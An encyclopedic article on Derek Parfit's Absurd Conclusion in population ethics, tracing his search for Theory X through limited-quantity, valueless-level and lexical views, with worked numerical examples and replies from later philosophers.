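# Parfit's Absurd Conclusion: when the value of extra lives depends on who else is living

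## Parfit's search for a theory that values both numbers and quality of life

The Absurd Conclusion is an objection in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, live. It applies to any theory that limits how much good extra happy lives can add within a period but does not limit how much bad extra suffering can add. On such a theory, the same lives, taken together, would be very bad if they were all lived in one century, but very good if they were spread over many centuries.

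The name "Absurd Conclusion" comes from chapter 18 of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the British philosopher Derek Parfit. He raised it as an objection to a theory he had built himself, adding each claim to fix a problem in the previous version. The conclusion is hard to judge without knowing why he added those claims.

### Theory X

Parfit came to the subject through choices that determine who will exist. In one example, a fourteen-year-old girl decides to have a child now instead of waiting until she is grown. Her child gets a bad start in life, and most people think she should have waited. But a child conceived years later would have been somebody else, so her decision was not worse for the child she has, whose life is worth living. Policies have the same effect on a larger scale. If a community uses up its resources, people centuries later will have a much lower quality of life. Yet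 those people would never have been born under a more careful policy, because the choice of policy changes who marries whom and when they conceive. Parfit called the difficulty of explaining what is wrong with such choices the Non-Identity Problem.

Parfit's first solution was a principle for choices in which the same number of people would live either way. On this principle, the worse outcome is the one whose inhabitants have the lower quality of life, even if they are different people. "Quality of life" means how much a life is worth living for the person living it, whether because of happiness or anything else. The principle gives the right answer about the girl, but it does not apply when the numbers differ, as they would under almost any real policy.

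Parfit was looking for a satisfactory theory of beneficence that would cover both kinds of case, which he called Theory X. Beard and Kaczmarek's *On Theory X and What Matters Most* lists his conditions for it. The theory must solve the Non-Identity Problem, avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and the Absurd Conclusion, and solve a further puzzle about adding people whose lives are worth living and who affect nobody else.

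### Quality, quantity and the Repugnant Conclusion

Parfit asks which of two possible states of the world during some period would be better. In A, there are ten billion people with a very high quality of life. In B, there are twice as many people, all of them worse off, though each life in B is more than half as much worth living as a life in A. "Better" here applies to outcomes rather than anyone's conduct, as when we say it would have been better if the Lisbon earthquake had never happened.

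The people in A have a higher quality of life, but the people in B together have more of whatever makes life worth living, just as two bottles more than half full hold more than one full bottle. Parfit calls this total "quantity", and it depends on both how many lives there are and how good each one is.

On the Total Principle, the best outcome has the greatest total quantity of well-being, which Greaves, in the survey *Population axiology*, writes as the number of people multiplied by their average well-being. On the Average Principle, an outcome is worse if the average quality of life, per life lived, is lower. If A has 10 billion people at level 100 and B has 20 billion at level 76, the totals are 1,000 billion and 1,520 billion, so B is better on the Total Principle and worse on the Average Principle. The two principles always agree when both outcomes contain the same number of people,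 which is why Parfit's same-number proposal could not settle the choice between them.

The Total Principle runs into trouble because the comparison need not stop at B. Parfit imagines a sequence of ever larger and ever worse-off populations that ends at Z, an enormous number of people whose lives are barely worth living. He asks the reader to picture these lives as uniformly drab, each with very little happiness. If a life in Z stands at level 1, Z contains the greater quantity once its population passes a trillion. The Total Principle therefore implies the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any large population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better.

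Parfit found this very hard to accept, and he did not think the case could be ignored just because it was remote. No one could actually choose between A and Z, because even a poor life requires resources. But that is only a technical obstacle, since anyone can imagine a life barely worth living and then imagine very many of them.

The Average Principle avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, since the average quality of life is far lower in Z than in A. Parfit thought it too extreme in the other direction, because it implies that a history in which only Adam and Eve ever live, wonderfully well, is better than one in which millions of people live almost as well. He had other objections to the principle, some of them stronger. He concluded that quality and quantity must both have value.

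That alone does not prevent Z from being the best outcome. Suppose a loss of quality counts so heavily that B would need ten times the quantity of A to make up for its worse lives. Z would then have to be larger than before, but with a large enough population it would still be best.

### A limit on the value of quantity

A more promising thought is that an extra good life adds less value the larger the population already is. Philosophers now call theories of this kind variable-value views. The entry *The Repugnant Conclusion* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with Noah, who on such a view had a much stronger obligation to procreate after the Flood than anyone has now. Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, defended principles of this kind, and Parfit acknowledged his influence. Sider (1991), in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*,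 recounts one of Hurka's supporting observations, that people go to great lengths to save the last few members of an endangered species simply because there are so few of them.

Declining value is not enough to block the Repugnant Conclusion, and Parfit uses two series of numbers to show why. Suppose that successive lives add

1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 ...

Each life adds less than the one before, and the amounts get as close to zero as anyone likes. Yet the sum has no upper limit. It passes 3 with the eleventh life and 10 with the 12,367th, and although it grows more and more slowly, it eventually passes any number at all. A large enough Z could therefore still overtake A. Now suppose instead that successive lives add

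1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 ...

The running total is 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, then 1.875. Each extra life adds something, but the total never reaches 2, however many lives are added. Only this steeper kind of decline limits the total value that extra lives can add.

To simplify the argument, Parfit replaced the smooth approach to a ceiling with a fixed limit. On his Limited Quantity View, a smaller quantity during any period is bad only if it falls below this limit, and extra quantity above it doesn't make the outcome better. He granted that the smooth version was more plausible, but dropped it because the two hardly differ for populations in the billions. He also thought most people would agree that the world's population had already, for practical purposes, reached the limit. This is why A contains ten billion people.

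To rank A above Z, the theory also needs a claim about quality. Parfit added the Two-Level Quality View, according to which it is bad if everyone who lives is worse off than everyone who would have lived instead. Other features of an outcome can outweigh this badness when the population is tiny, so millions of very good lives can be better than Adam and Eve alone. But when A already has ten billion people, Z's extra quantity lies above the limit and adds no value, while its lower quality still counts against it. Z is therefore worse than A whatever its size. Parfit knew that the Two-Level Quality View applies to few real cases, since real policies seldom leave everybody in one outcome worse off than everybody in the other. It was a placeholder for a more complicated claim about quality.

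A ceiling can also work without a separate claim about quality. In Greaves's version, the value of a population is its average well-being multiplied by a function of its size that rises with size but never exceeds a ceiling, g*. A population with an average well-being of 1 can therefore never be worth more than g*, however large it grows. A population with an average well-being of 100 is worth more than g* once it is large enough for the function to exceed g*/100.

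How much protection this gives depends on where the limit lies. In *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, Spears and Stefánsson (2024) examined two leading variable-value views. They assumed a very weak form of the judgement that adding good lives does not make things worse, and used plausible figures for the size and welfare of the human population over all time. On these assumptions, both views were nearly the same as the Total Principle, and had implications that should repel anyone who rejects that principle only because of the Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit avoids this problem by setting his limit at or below the size of the present population, but he must then hold that adding another billion good lives to the world today would add no value.

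Parfit opened his discussion by separating the question of how many people there should be during a certain period from the question of how many there should ever be. He called the second question awesome and said that no complete moral theory could avoid it, but he put it off. The ceiling in his Limited Quantity View therefore applies "during any period", to each period separately. If one century reaches the limit, ten billion good lives in the next century still count in full. Greaves, by contrast, uses populations that include everyone who ever lives. The Average Principle, in the form that Parfit thought its defenders ought to hold, also covers all of history.

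### The Two Hells

So far the theory concerns lives worth living. To test it on lives that are not, Parfit imagined two ways the last generation in history might live before the sun explodes. In Hell One, ten innocent people each suffer great agony for fifty years. They would kill themselves if they could. In Hell Two, ten million innocent people each suffer agony just as great for fifty years minus a day.

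The Average Principle implies that Hell One is worse because each person in it suffers for one day more, and the Two-Level Quality View supports the same conclusion for the same reason. Parfit accepted that this makes Hell One worse in one respect. But the extra day adds less than a hundredth of one per cent to each person's suffering, while Hell Two contains almost a million times as much suffering in total. He judged that the greater total easily outweighs the extra day.

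Someone who accepts a limit on the value of happiness might want a matching limit on the badness of suffering. Under what Parfit called the Limited Suffering Principle, a greater sum of suffering at any time is bad unless the sum is already above a certain limit. Above that limit, it would not be bad at all if more people had to endure extreme agony. He thought this much harder to believe than the Repugnant Conclusion.

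A theory that Sider constructed, without endorsing it, illustrates such a limit. It ranks people with bad lives from the worst off upwards and gives each one slightly less weight than the one before. If each weight is the previous one divided by 1.01, and every life stands at -100, then ten such lives have a combined value of about -957 and ten million have a value of about -10,100. Hell Two therefore comes out worse, but increasing the number of victims from ten million to ten billion would make no perceptible difference, because the total would still be about -10,100. The difficulty remains in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), in which William MacAskill proposes a new candidate for Theory X. His theory treats good and bad experiences symmetrically and puts a bound on both, and he concedes that its implications for some very bad worlds are "hard to stomach".

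The Two Hells show only that a limit on the badness of suffering, if there is one, lies well above the suffering of ten people. A defender of the Limited Suffering Principle could set the limit at a billion victims and still agree with Parfit about both Hells. Ruling out any limit requires the further judgement that one more person in extreme agony is always just as bad, however many others are in the same state. Parfit relied on that judgement directly, and few people would want to deny it.

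Parfit thought most people would prefer the same amount of suffering to be spread thinly over more lives. The claim about quality already allows for this preference, so he did not infer that only quantity matters for suffering.

### The Ridiculous Conclusion

The theory now limited the value of happiness but not the badness of suffering, and this soon led to a problem. Imagine a population far larger than the present one, most of it on Earth-like planets that have drifted into the Solar System. Everyone has a much higher quality of life than people have today, but also suffers intensely at some point, as may happen even in an excellent life. The higher quality of life makes this outcome better by a fixed amount, G. The happiness in the extra lives adds nothing, because the value of quantity has reached its limit, but the suffering in each extra life makes the outcome worse by a small amount,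 s. Once the number of extra lives exceeds G divided by s, the theory implies that the larger population is worse than the present one, even though everyone in it is far better off. Parfit, developing an argument of Richard Sikora's, called this the Ridiculous Conclusion.

Parfit's solution was to distinguish suffering by the life in which it occurs. Suffering is compensated if the life that contains it is worth living, and uncompensated if that life is not. Compensated suffering can still make an outcome worse when it adds pain to a life someone is already living, for example when someone whose life has gone well suffers intensely near the end of it. But Parfit denied that an outcome is worse because an extra person exists whose life includes some suffering and is still well worth living. It would still have been better if the extra life had contained no pain, because its quality would then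 have been even higher.

The obvious objection is that if the pain in the extra lives does not count against the outcome, the happiness in those lives must outweigh it, yet the theory was supposed to have stopped counting extra happiness. Parfit replied by separating a life's personal value, which is its value to the person who lives it, from its moral value, which is what it contributes to the outcome. In the extra lives, happiness outweighs suffering for the people themselves, so their lives are worth living. It does not follow that their existence makes the outcome better. Their suffering does not make it worse either, because the happiness within those lives already outweighs it.

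Parfit's reply uses a distinction that the theory already needed. Anyone who limits the value of quantity has accepted that a life can be very good for the person who lives it and add nothing to the value of the outcome. But the reply treats some similar lives very differently. Suppose two lives contain equally severe suffering, but one is just worth living and the other falls just short. Adding the first to a full world makes the outcome no worse, while all the suffering in the second counts against the outcome. A critic could object to this, but the Absurd Conclusion does not depend on it, because the unfortunate people in Parfit's case have lives that fall well short of being worth living.

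After these revisions, Parfit's candidate for Theory X came to three claims:

1. Quality always has value. It is always bad if people are worse off than people might have been.
2. Quantity has value too, but within any period that value has an upper limit.
3. Uncompensated suffering is always bad, and its badness has no limit. One more person who suffers and has a life not worth living is equally bad however many other people there are, and however happy they may be.

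## The same people in one century or in many

Parfit (1984) tested these three claims together in *Reasons and Persons*. He imagined a population that almost anyone would prefer to the present one, then imagined it growing larger and larger.

### A better world that turns bad as it grows

The comparison starts from the world's actual population in the last quarter of the twentieth century. The imagined population is larger, and most of it again lives on extra planets in the Solar System. These planets serve only to make room for so many people at once, and the argument does not depend on whether people on different planets know about each other.

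Nearly everyone in this population has a much higher quality of life than people have today, but one person in each ten billion has a life that is not worth living. This person may have a disease that prevents any development, causes pain that nobody can wholly relieve, and kills within a few years, or may have a lifelong and distressing mental illness. Parfit designed the case to exclude other moral questions. These people suffer through bad luck, and nobody tortures them for the benefit of the rest. They do not kill themselves, either because they never develop or because of the nature of their illness. Most of the others think it would be wrong to kill them, and do what they can to relieve their suffering.

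It is hard to judge what proportion of people today have lives that are not worth living, but it is clearly far higher than one in ten billion. The imagined population could therefore be many times the size of ours and still contain fewer such people. If there were ten thousand of them today, the imagined population would have to reach 100 trillion before it contained as many. Below that size, it is in no way worse than the present population and is better in two ways, since most people have much better lives and there is less uncompensated suffering.

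Now suppose that the population grows while the quality of life stays the same. The quantity of happiness is already above the limit, so on Parfit's theory the extra people add nothing good. But each further ten billion people include one more life of uncompensated suffering, which is as bad as each of the others. Parfit wrote, "Badness that could be unlimited must be able to outweigh limited goodness." With enough growth, the population becomes worse than the present one. With more growth still, its existence becomes bad in itself, and it would be better if nobody lived during that period.

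A defender of the theory might answer that an empty century would still be worse overall, because nobody could live after it. Parfit replied by comparing two whole histories, one with no future people and one in which every future period contains a population of the kind just described. If each of these populations is bad in itself, the theory implies that the history with no future people would be better, even though all but one in ten billion of the future people in the other history would have lives far better than most people have now.

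### The two outcomes

The Absurd Conclusion comes from comparing two ways the same lives might be spread over time. In the one-century outcome, an enormous number of extra people live during a single future century on planets that have joined the Solar System, while Earth's population is similar to today's. In the many-century outcome, the same number of extra people are spread over very many future centuries, with ten billion living in each. In both outcomes, one in every ten billion has a life not worth living. Parfit lets us suppose that all the lives ever lived are the same in number and quality in the two outcomes.

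His theory implies that the one-century outcome would be very bad, much worse than if none of the extra people lived, and that the many-century outcome would be very good.

A simple example, with numbers that are not Parfit's, shows how this happens. It leaves out the Earth's ordinary population and any separate value that quality has. Suppose each life worth living counts 1, up to a limit of 10 billion in any century, and each life not worth living counts -100, without limit. A group is 10 billion people, one of them unfortunate, and there are a billion groups.

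- If they all live in one century, the good lives count 10 billion and the bad lives count -100 billion. The total is -90 billion.
- If one group lives in each of a billion centuries, each century is worth 10 billion minus about 100. The total is about 10 billion billion, or 10¹⁹.

In the one-century outcome, the first group uses up the whole limit, and each of the other 999,999,999 groups adds only the suffering of its unfortunate member. In the many-century outcome, each group has its own century and so its own limit. The single century is good while it contains fewer than 100 million groups, worth nothing at 100 million, and bad beyond that. Different numbers would change where this point falls, but there would still be one. If a bad life counted as only -1, the century would turn bad after ten billion groups. Giving a fixed extra value to the high quality of life would also only delay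 the change.

The many-century total also depends on how long a period is. If the limit of 10 billion applied to each millennium, it would cover ten centuries at once, and the same history would be worth about 10¹⁸ instead of 10¹⁹. Parfit could make his objection without saying how long a period is, but anyone who wanted to keep the theory would have to specify it.

### Whether inequality explains the difference

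Parfit considered the possibility that inequality is worse within a generation than between generations, perhaps because the people affected share a world. If so, putting the same people in one century rather than many might make things worse, because inequality between generations would become inequality among contemporaries.

He replied that the inequality is the same in both outcomes, since each extra group of ten billion people includes one who is much worse off than all the others. Even when the groups are spread over many centuries, each unfortunate person still lives alongside the rest of their group, who are far better off.

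This reply assumes that we should measure inequality by proportions. Someone could instead count every pair of contemporaries in which one person is much worse off than the other. On that measure, the single century contains a billion times as much inequality, because each unfortunate person has 10¹⁹ better-off contemporaries instead of 10¹⁰. But this would not help the theory much, because none of its three claims is about inequality among contemporaries, and the calculation above gave inequality no weight. A theory that did give it weight might provide a reason to prefer the many-century outcome, but its defenders would still have to explain why the inequality is bad enough to outweigh 10¹⁹ excellent lives.

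### Two separate problems

Parfit's limit applies to each period separately, and only to what is good. To see the effect of each choice, we can run the example again on four theories. If a theory also has a limit on the bad, we set it at 10 billion, the same as the limit on the good.

| Where the limit applies | What it limits | All in one century | Over a billion centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each century | Good only | -90 billion | About 10¹⁹ |
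| Each century | Good and bad | 0 | About 10¹⁹ |
| All of history | Good only | -90 billion | -90 billion |
| All of history | Good and bad | 0 | 0 |

Timing matters whenever the limit on the good applies to each century, whether or not the bad is also limited. With both limits, the one-century outcome is worth nothing instead of being bad, while the same lives spread over a billion centuries are worth 10¹⁹. Timing makes no difference when the limit covers all of history. But if that limit is on the good alone, both outcomes are bad, including the one that Parfit's theory ranked as very good.

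Of the four theories, only Parfit's implies the Absurd Conclusion in full, with one outcome very bad and the other very good. But a theory that limits badness could produce the same kind of reversal, as long as the bad within a century could exceed the good. If the limit on the bad were 50 billion per century, for example, the one-century outcome would be worth -40 billion and the many-century outcome about 10¹⁹.

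For the same reason, applying the same rule to good and bad lives may not be enough. Sider's theory ignores dates. It ranks good lives from the best downwards and gives them the same shrinking weights as bad ones. Suppose that each weight is the previous one divided by 1.0000000001. Good lives at level 1 can never add up to more than about 10 billion, but bad lives at level -100 can add up to about -1,000 billion, because each is a hundred times as far from zero. A single group is worth about 6.3 billion, but a billion groups are worth about -85 billion, whether they live in one century or in many.

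### "Another Absurd Conclusion"

Beard and Kaczmarek point out that Parfit never defined exactly what is absurd about his conclusion. The absurdity may be that it treats space and time differently, since adding people elsewhere at the same time soon stops making things better, while adding people at a later time keeps doing so. They find this odd because physics treats space and time as very similar. If that were the only problem, it could easily be solved by letting the value of good lives diminish as the population grows, wherever and whenever people live.

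They think this remedy leads to an equally absurd conclusion, which they call "Another Absurd Conclusion". If a population is very good, adding more groups with the same number of people and the same distribution of good and bad lives can make the whole worse each time, until it is very bad. On such a theory, it might be good that there is life on Earth, despite the suffering here, but bad if there were also life on many other planets where lives were no worse than on Earth.

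The third row of the table shows this. One group is worth 10 billion minus about 100, which is very good. Each further group adds no value for its excellent lives, since the limit has already been reached, and subtracts 100 for its unfortunate member. Beyond 100 million groups, the total falls below zero. Parfit's derivation already contained a version of this result, when he enlarged a good population within a single century until its existence was bad. Applying the limit to all of history instead of to each century removes the difference that timing made, but then adding enough of these groups makes the total negative whichever centuries they live in.

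The same difficulty comes up in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how hard it would be to achieve a near-best future. Suppose that there are equal limits on good and bad, and that a flourishing civilisation around one star would get at least halfway to the limit on the good. If civilisation spread to 10²² stars and only one part in 10²² of it were bad, the bad part would still amount to a whole star system's worth, enough to get at least halfway to the limit on the bad. An almost perfect future would therefore achieve less than half of the possible value. If there were no limit on the bad, an even smaller proportion of bad could outweigh the good in any utopia.

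These results depend on adding up the good and the bad separately. A theory could instead subtract the bad from the good first and apply the limit to the balance. Since each of Parfit's groups contains far more good than bad, a billion of them in one century would then be worth 10 billion, the most a century can be worth. *No Easy Eutopia* describes a drawback. A future might contain a million galaxies full of bad things and just enough good elsewhere to balance them, making the whole no better than extinction. If one flourishing civilisation around a single star is enough to get most of the way to the limit, adding it would make this future nearly ideal.

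### Concurrent and consecutive lives

Parfit blamed the asymmetry between good and bad, and concluded that he had to give it up. He kept to that diagnosis decades later in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016), where he argued that we cannot plausibly say that bad lives matter less and less as their number grows, or that this is true only of good lives. This objection does not refer to periods, so it applies equally to theories whose limit covers all of history.

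Meacham's statement of the problem in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* leads to a different diagnosis. He compares two worlds with the same number of people, all with the same well-being. In the concurrent world, they all come into existence and die together. In the consecutive world, each person dies before the next comes into existence. For Meacham, a theory runs into trouble if, for some number of people and some level of well-being, it permits us to bring about only one of these worlds. His own theory permits both.

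Nobody in Meacham's worlds needs to suffer, so the result doesn't depend on the asymmetry between good and bad. Under a limit of 10 billion per century, 20 billion good lives count for only 10 billion if lived concurrently, but for the full 20 billion if lived consecutively. If we ought to bring about the better outcome, only the consecutive world is permissible. Adding a limit on the badness of suffering would not change this. Replacing the limit per century with one for all of history would make the two worlds equally good, but it would not avoid "Another Absurd Conclusion". A theory can therefore solve the problem Parfit diagnosed without solving the one Meacham's test identifies, and vice versa.

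Meacham's version covers more theories, but it is also easier to resist. According to Beard and Kaczmarek, the view behind the Absurd Conclusion is that how many people exist at any one time matters less than how long humanity lasts. They report that Parfit attributed this view mainly to the philosopher Peter Singer, and that he seems to have found it attractive himself at one point. Someone who holds it may readily accept that a long succession of generations is better than one enormous generation with equally good lives. Parfit's case is harder to accept because it also requires the claim that the enormous generation is so bad that it would be better if none of its people had lived, although all but one in ten billion of them have excellent lives.

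### Principles that escape the objection

The Total Principle ranks the two outcomes as equally good. With the numbers above, the total is 10¹⁹ minus about 101 billion in both cases, because every life counts at its full value whatever its date. The Average Principle also ranks them equally if the average covers everyone who ever lives, since that average is about 0.99999999 in both outcomes. Neither principle implies "Another Absurd Conclusion", because adding another group of the same kind raises the total and leaves the average unchanged.

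Some theories with a limit also avoid the Absurd Conclusion. Greaves's version limits how much population size can multiply average well-being, and the average combines good lives with bad ones before the limit has any effect. If the population includes everyone who ever lives, the two outcomes have the same value, and adding more groups of the same kind can only bring that value closer to the limit. The Absurd Conclusion is therefore not an objection to every theory on which extra lives add less and less value.

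Some principles based on averages do take timing into account. One is the Sum of Averages View, which Grill defends and Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023) discuss in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*. It adds together the average welfare of each generation or birth cohort. If each century contains one generation, the one-century outcome is worth slightly less than 1, and the many-century outcome is worth almost a billion. The view values the same lives very differently depending on when people live them, so it fails Meacham's test. But it does not imply Parfit's Absurd Conclusion, because both values are positive.

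## How Parfit and others try to avoid the conclusion

Parfit could remove the asymmetry between good and bad lives by either limiting the badness of suffering or dropping the limit on the value of good lives. He had already rejected a limit on the badness of suffering when he discussed the Two Hells, so he dropped the limit on value.

This avoids the Absurd Conclusion completely. If every excellent life counts in full whenever someone lives it, how we divide history into periods makes no difference. In the example with a billion groups, the one-century and many-century outcomes are both worth about 10¹⁹. This also avoids "Another Absurd Conclusion", because each further group adds far more good than bad.

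But the limit was meant to block the Repugnant Conclusion, and without it a large enough Z can again be better than A. Parfit therefore considered two other ways to rank Z below A. In both, the value a life adds depends on how good that life is, regardless of how many people are alive in the same century.

### The Valueless Level

On one proposal, quantity has no value in lives below a certain quality, which Parfit called the Valueless Level. A life below this level can still be worth living, so it has personal value, but it does not make the outcome better. If all the lives in Z are below this level, adding more of them does not make Z better.

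A sudden cut-off would be hard to believe, so Parfit made the change gradual. An excellent life adds its full personal value to the outcome. Further down the scale, a life adds less than its personal value, and the gap widens until a life at the Valueless Level adds nothing. There is no limit to the value that extra lives above this level can add.

Parfit considered the objection that this theory contradicts itself. Suppose everyone in outcomes J and K is below the Valueless Level, and K has twice as many people as J, all worse off. If none of these lives has any value, J can't be better than K. Yet Parfit wanted to say that J is better, because its people have a higher quality of life. He answered that quantity is only one of the things that make outcomes better. Adding more people like those in J would not improve J, but J is still better than K because quality has value of its own.

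### The Lexical View

The other proposal, the Lexical View, uses two levels. Lives below the lower level are Mediocre, and lives above the higher one are Blissful. On this view, an extra life worth living always makes things better, and there is no limit to the value of such lives, but no number of Mediocre lives could have as much value as one Blissful life. So if everyone in A is Blissful and everyone in Z is Mediocre, Z is worse than A however many people Z contains.

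Parfit compared this with Cardinal Newman's claim that no amount of pain could be as bad as the least amount of sin. He granted that such claims are easier to accept about things as different as pain and sin. They also have some appeal when we compare people with simple animals. Even if oysters are conscious and have lives worth living, it is plausible that no number of oyster lives would be worth as much as the life of Socrates. The Lexical View requires a similar claim about two groups of human beings, all with lives worth living.

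### A future worse than no future

Both proposals avoid the Absurd Conclusion, but Parfit found that each has two unwelcome implications of its own. He labelled them (A) and (R). On the theory with a Valueless Level, they are:

- (A) Suppose that there would always be an enormous number of people, and that for each person who suffers and has a life not worth living, ten billion people would have lives worth living that are not quite as good as the Valueless Level. This future would be worse than one with no people.
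- (R) For any ten billion people with a very high quality of life, there is some much larger population that would be better, even though its members have lives barely above the Valueless Level.

Conclusion (A) follows because the ten billion lives add nothing, while each sufferer makes the outcome worse. If a life of suffering counts as -100, a future with a billion sufferers has a quantity worth -100 billion, however many other people live in it. Parfit allowed that the absence of any future people might count as a loss of quality. But the size of that loss would be fixed, while the badness of the suffering grows with the population, so in a large enough population the suffering is worse.

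Conclusion (R) follows because the theory no longer limits the value of lives above the level. A life just above the level adds very little value, but enough of these lives together add more than ten billion excellent ones. This is the Repugnant Conclusion with a higher minimum quality of life.

How bad each conclusion is depends on where the Valueless Level lies. Suppose a life at 0 is just short of being worth living and the people in A are at 100. If the Valueless Level is 2, (A) concerns people whose lives are hardly worth living, and we might accept it. But (R) then implies that enough people at 3 would be better than ten billion at 100. If the level is 80, (R) is easy to accept, since it implies only that enough people at 81 would be better. But (A) then implies that a future in which nearly everyone lives at 79 would be worse than no future at all. The level also cannot be above the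 quality of life of the fortunate people in Parfit's original case, because the one-century and many-century outcomes would then both be very bad.

A defender might choose a middle level and hope that both conclusions become tolerable. But the conclusion in (A) does not depend on the figure of ten billion. Since lives below the level add nothing, the theory implies the same conclusion if only one person in a trillion trillion suffers. A middle level therefore still implies that a vast number of fairly good lives cannot make up for a far smaller number of bad ones.

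Parfit argued in an endnote that the Lexical View does not avoid (A), even though it gives some value to every life worth living. On this view, ten billion Mediocre lives have less value than one Blissful life, so a single life of suffering more than outweighs them. The Lexical View therefore implies a version of (A) about Mediocre lives. It also implies a version of (R), because quantity can still outweigh quality among lives above the Mediocre Level.

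In his endnote, Parfit assumes that a life of suffering is at least as bad as a Blissful life is good. Someone could deny this and hold that ten billion Mediocre lives make up for one sufferer. But then a million times as many Mediocre lives could make up for a million sufferers, and so on for any number of sufferers. Since one Blissful life is worth more than any number of Mediocre lives, one Blissful life would also make up for any number of sufferers. That is at least as hard to believe as (A), and it conflicts with the judgement about suffering that led Parfit to give up his earlier theory.

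Parfit thought (A) less absurd than the Absurd Conclusion and (R) less repugnant than the Repugnant Conclusion, but he found both implausible and wrote that "we have not wholly solved this problem".

### Parfit's later view

Parfit returned to the question in his 2016 paper, where he called variable-value views on which the total value of good lives has an upper limit Diminishing Value Views. On these views, as he stated them, the value of an extra person depends on how many others exist at the same level of well-being. His objection rests on the badness of suffering, not on periods of time, and includes the claim that diminishing value cannot plausibly apply to good lives alone. He did not argue for that claim there, but the case in *Reasons and Persons* of a population that turns bad as it grows provides an argument for it.

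Parfit replaced these theories with the Simple View, which holds that anyone's existence is in itself good if their life is worth living, and that this goodness neither diminishes as more people exist nor has an upper limit. The Simple View rules out the Valueless Level because even a life barely worth living adds some value. Parfit had come to think that giving such lives no value was more extreme than giving them a lesser kind of value.

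The lesser kind of value comes from the Imprecise Lexical View, which holds that the existence of many people with some high quality of life is better than that of any number of people whose lives, though worth living, are in certain ways much less good. Parfit was thinking of the loss of whole kinds of good, such as art, science, deep love and friendship. A standard objection is that excellent and poor lives lie on a continuum, so it seems arbitrary to pick a point on it and claim that everything above is worth more than any amount of what lies just below. The word "imprecise" refers to Parfit's answer to this objection.

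The objection can be turned into what Parfit called the Continuum Argument, a proof of the Repugnant Conclusion. Its premise is that the existence of enough extra people can always outweigh a slight loss in everyone's quality of life. So B is better than A, C is better than B, and in the end Z is better than A.

Parfit replied that many comparisons of value have no precise answer, even for someone who knows all the facts. Bach and Einstein may be equally great geniuses, but they could not be precisely equal in the way that two sticks can be equal in length. Unlike precise equality, imprecise equality need not hold across a series of comparisons. Being a fairly successful writer might be no worse for you than being a doctor, and being a doctor might be no worse than being a slightly more successful writer. Yet being a fairly successful writer is worse than being a slightly more successful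 one. In the same way, each population in the series might be imprecisely as good as the one before, although Z is much worse than A.

He illustrated this with imaginary people who stop developing at different ages. The best adult lives might not be lexically better than the best lives of people who stop developing at twelve, and those might not be lexically better than the best lives of people who stop at eleven. But the adult lives could still be lexically better than any number of lives with only the pleasures of a baby.

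Broome (2025) argues in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy* that the Continuum Argument is invalid even if value is perfectly precise. Each population in a series can be larger and better than the last, with lower well-being, without the series ever reaching Z. For example, well-being could fall from 100 to 90, 85, 82.5 and so on without ever reaching 80. The argument therefore needs the stronger premise that some finite series of improvements leads all the way to Z. Broome thinks this premise loses its appeal once we see that the series can level off.

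Parfit thought another argument was harder to answer. In World A, some people live at level 100. In Raised A Plus, the same number live at 101 and a million times as many others live at 95. World B has as many people as Raised A Plus, all at 99. Parfit accepted that Raised A Plus is better than A. B also seems better than Raised A Plus, since its people have more well-being in total and share it equally. But then B is better than A, and repeating the argument often enough leads to Z. To block this argument, Parfit claimed that B and Raised A Plus are only imprecisely equally good, because the best lives are slightly worse in B. Yet in the move to B, the best-off people would lose only two levels, while a million times as many would gain four. Parfit admitted that his claim was not plausible in itself, and accepted it only because he found the Repugnant Conclusion much harder to believe.

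Parfit does not return to (A) in his 2016 paper, and imprecision does not remove the problem. On the Imprecise Lexical View, some number of excellent lives is better than any number of much less good ones. If ten billion of the less good lives could make up for each sufferer, that fixed number of excellent lives could make up for any number of sufferers. To deny this, Parfit would have to accept a version of (A).

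### Replies from other philosophers

Beard and Kaczmarek note that the Absurd Conclusion has received much less attention than the other problems Parfit set for Theory X. Only a few philosophers have replied to it directly.

In *What's really wrong with the Limited Quantity View*, Mulgan (2001) argues that Parfit's argument against that view fails. But he also presents a new, more general objection, which he thinks defeats the view along with a broad range of other utilitarian theories.

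Meacham counts Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin among the philosophers who deny that "better than" is transitive. On their view, B can be better than A, C better than B, and so on down the series, without Z being better than A. That would block this route to the Repugnant Conclusion without any limit on the value of good lives.

This is a larger concession than Parfit's. Parfit gave up transitivity only for relations such as "not worse than", and only where value is imprecise. If "better than" itself is not transitive, every outcome in a set may be worse than some other outcome in the set, and then it is unclear which we should choose.

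Meacham keeps transitivity but gives up the idea that a fixed ranking of outcomes determines what we ought to do. On his theory, an act is permissible if no other available act does less harm. To find the harm in an outcome, we compare each person's well-being with the highest level they would have in any available outcome, counting non-existence as 0, and add up the shortfalls.

Different people may exist in different outcomes, so the theory needs a rule for who counts as the same person. Meacham matches people who already exist with themselves, then pairs as many of the remaining people as possible, one to one, choosing the pairing that gives the least harm. If the only options are Parfit's two outcomes, this pairs each fortunate person in the one-century outcome with an equally fortunate person in the many-century outcome, and each sufferer with someone who suffers equally. Nobody falls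 below their highest level, so neither outcome involves any harm and both are permissible.

A drawback of Meacham's view is that adding an option can make another option wrong. Suppose we can create nobody, or create one person at level 5. Neither choice harms anyone, so both are permissible. If we could also create that person at level 10, creating them at level 5 would harm them by 5 units and would be wrong, though creating nobody would still be permissible. Meacham accepts this. He proves that if a theory always permits some option and gives the intuitive answers in all the cases that make up the Mere Addition Paradox, Parfit's puzzle about adding people with lives worth living, then what it permits must depend on the other options in this way.

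In Parfit's case, it matters a great deal which other options are available. If we could also choose a future with no people, a sufferer at -100 could have been at 0, so each sufferer would count as 100 units of harm. With a billion groups, the one-century and many-century outcomes would each involve 100 billion units of harm. The empty future would involve none, because nobody would exist in it to be harmed. Meacham's theory therefore makes the empty future the only permissible choice, even though all but one in ten billion people in the other outcomes would have excellent lives. The theory treats those two outcomes alike, but its verdict is harsher than that of (A), which applies only to lives below a threshold.

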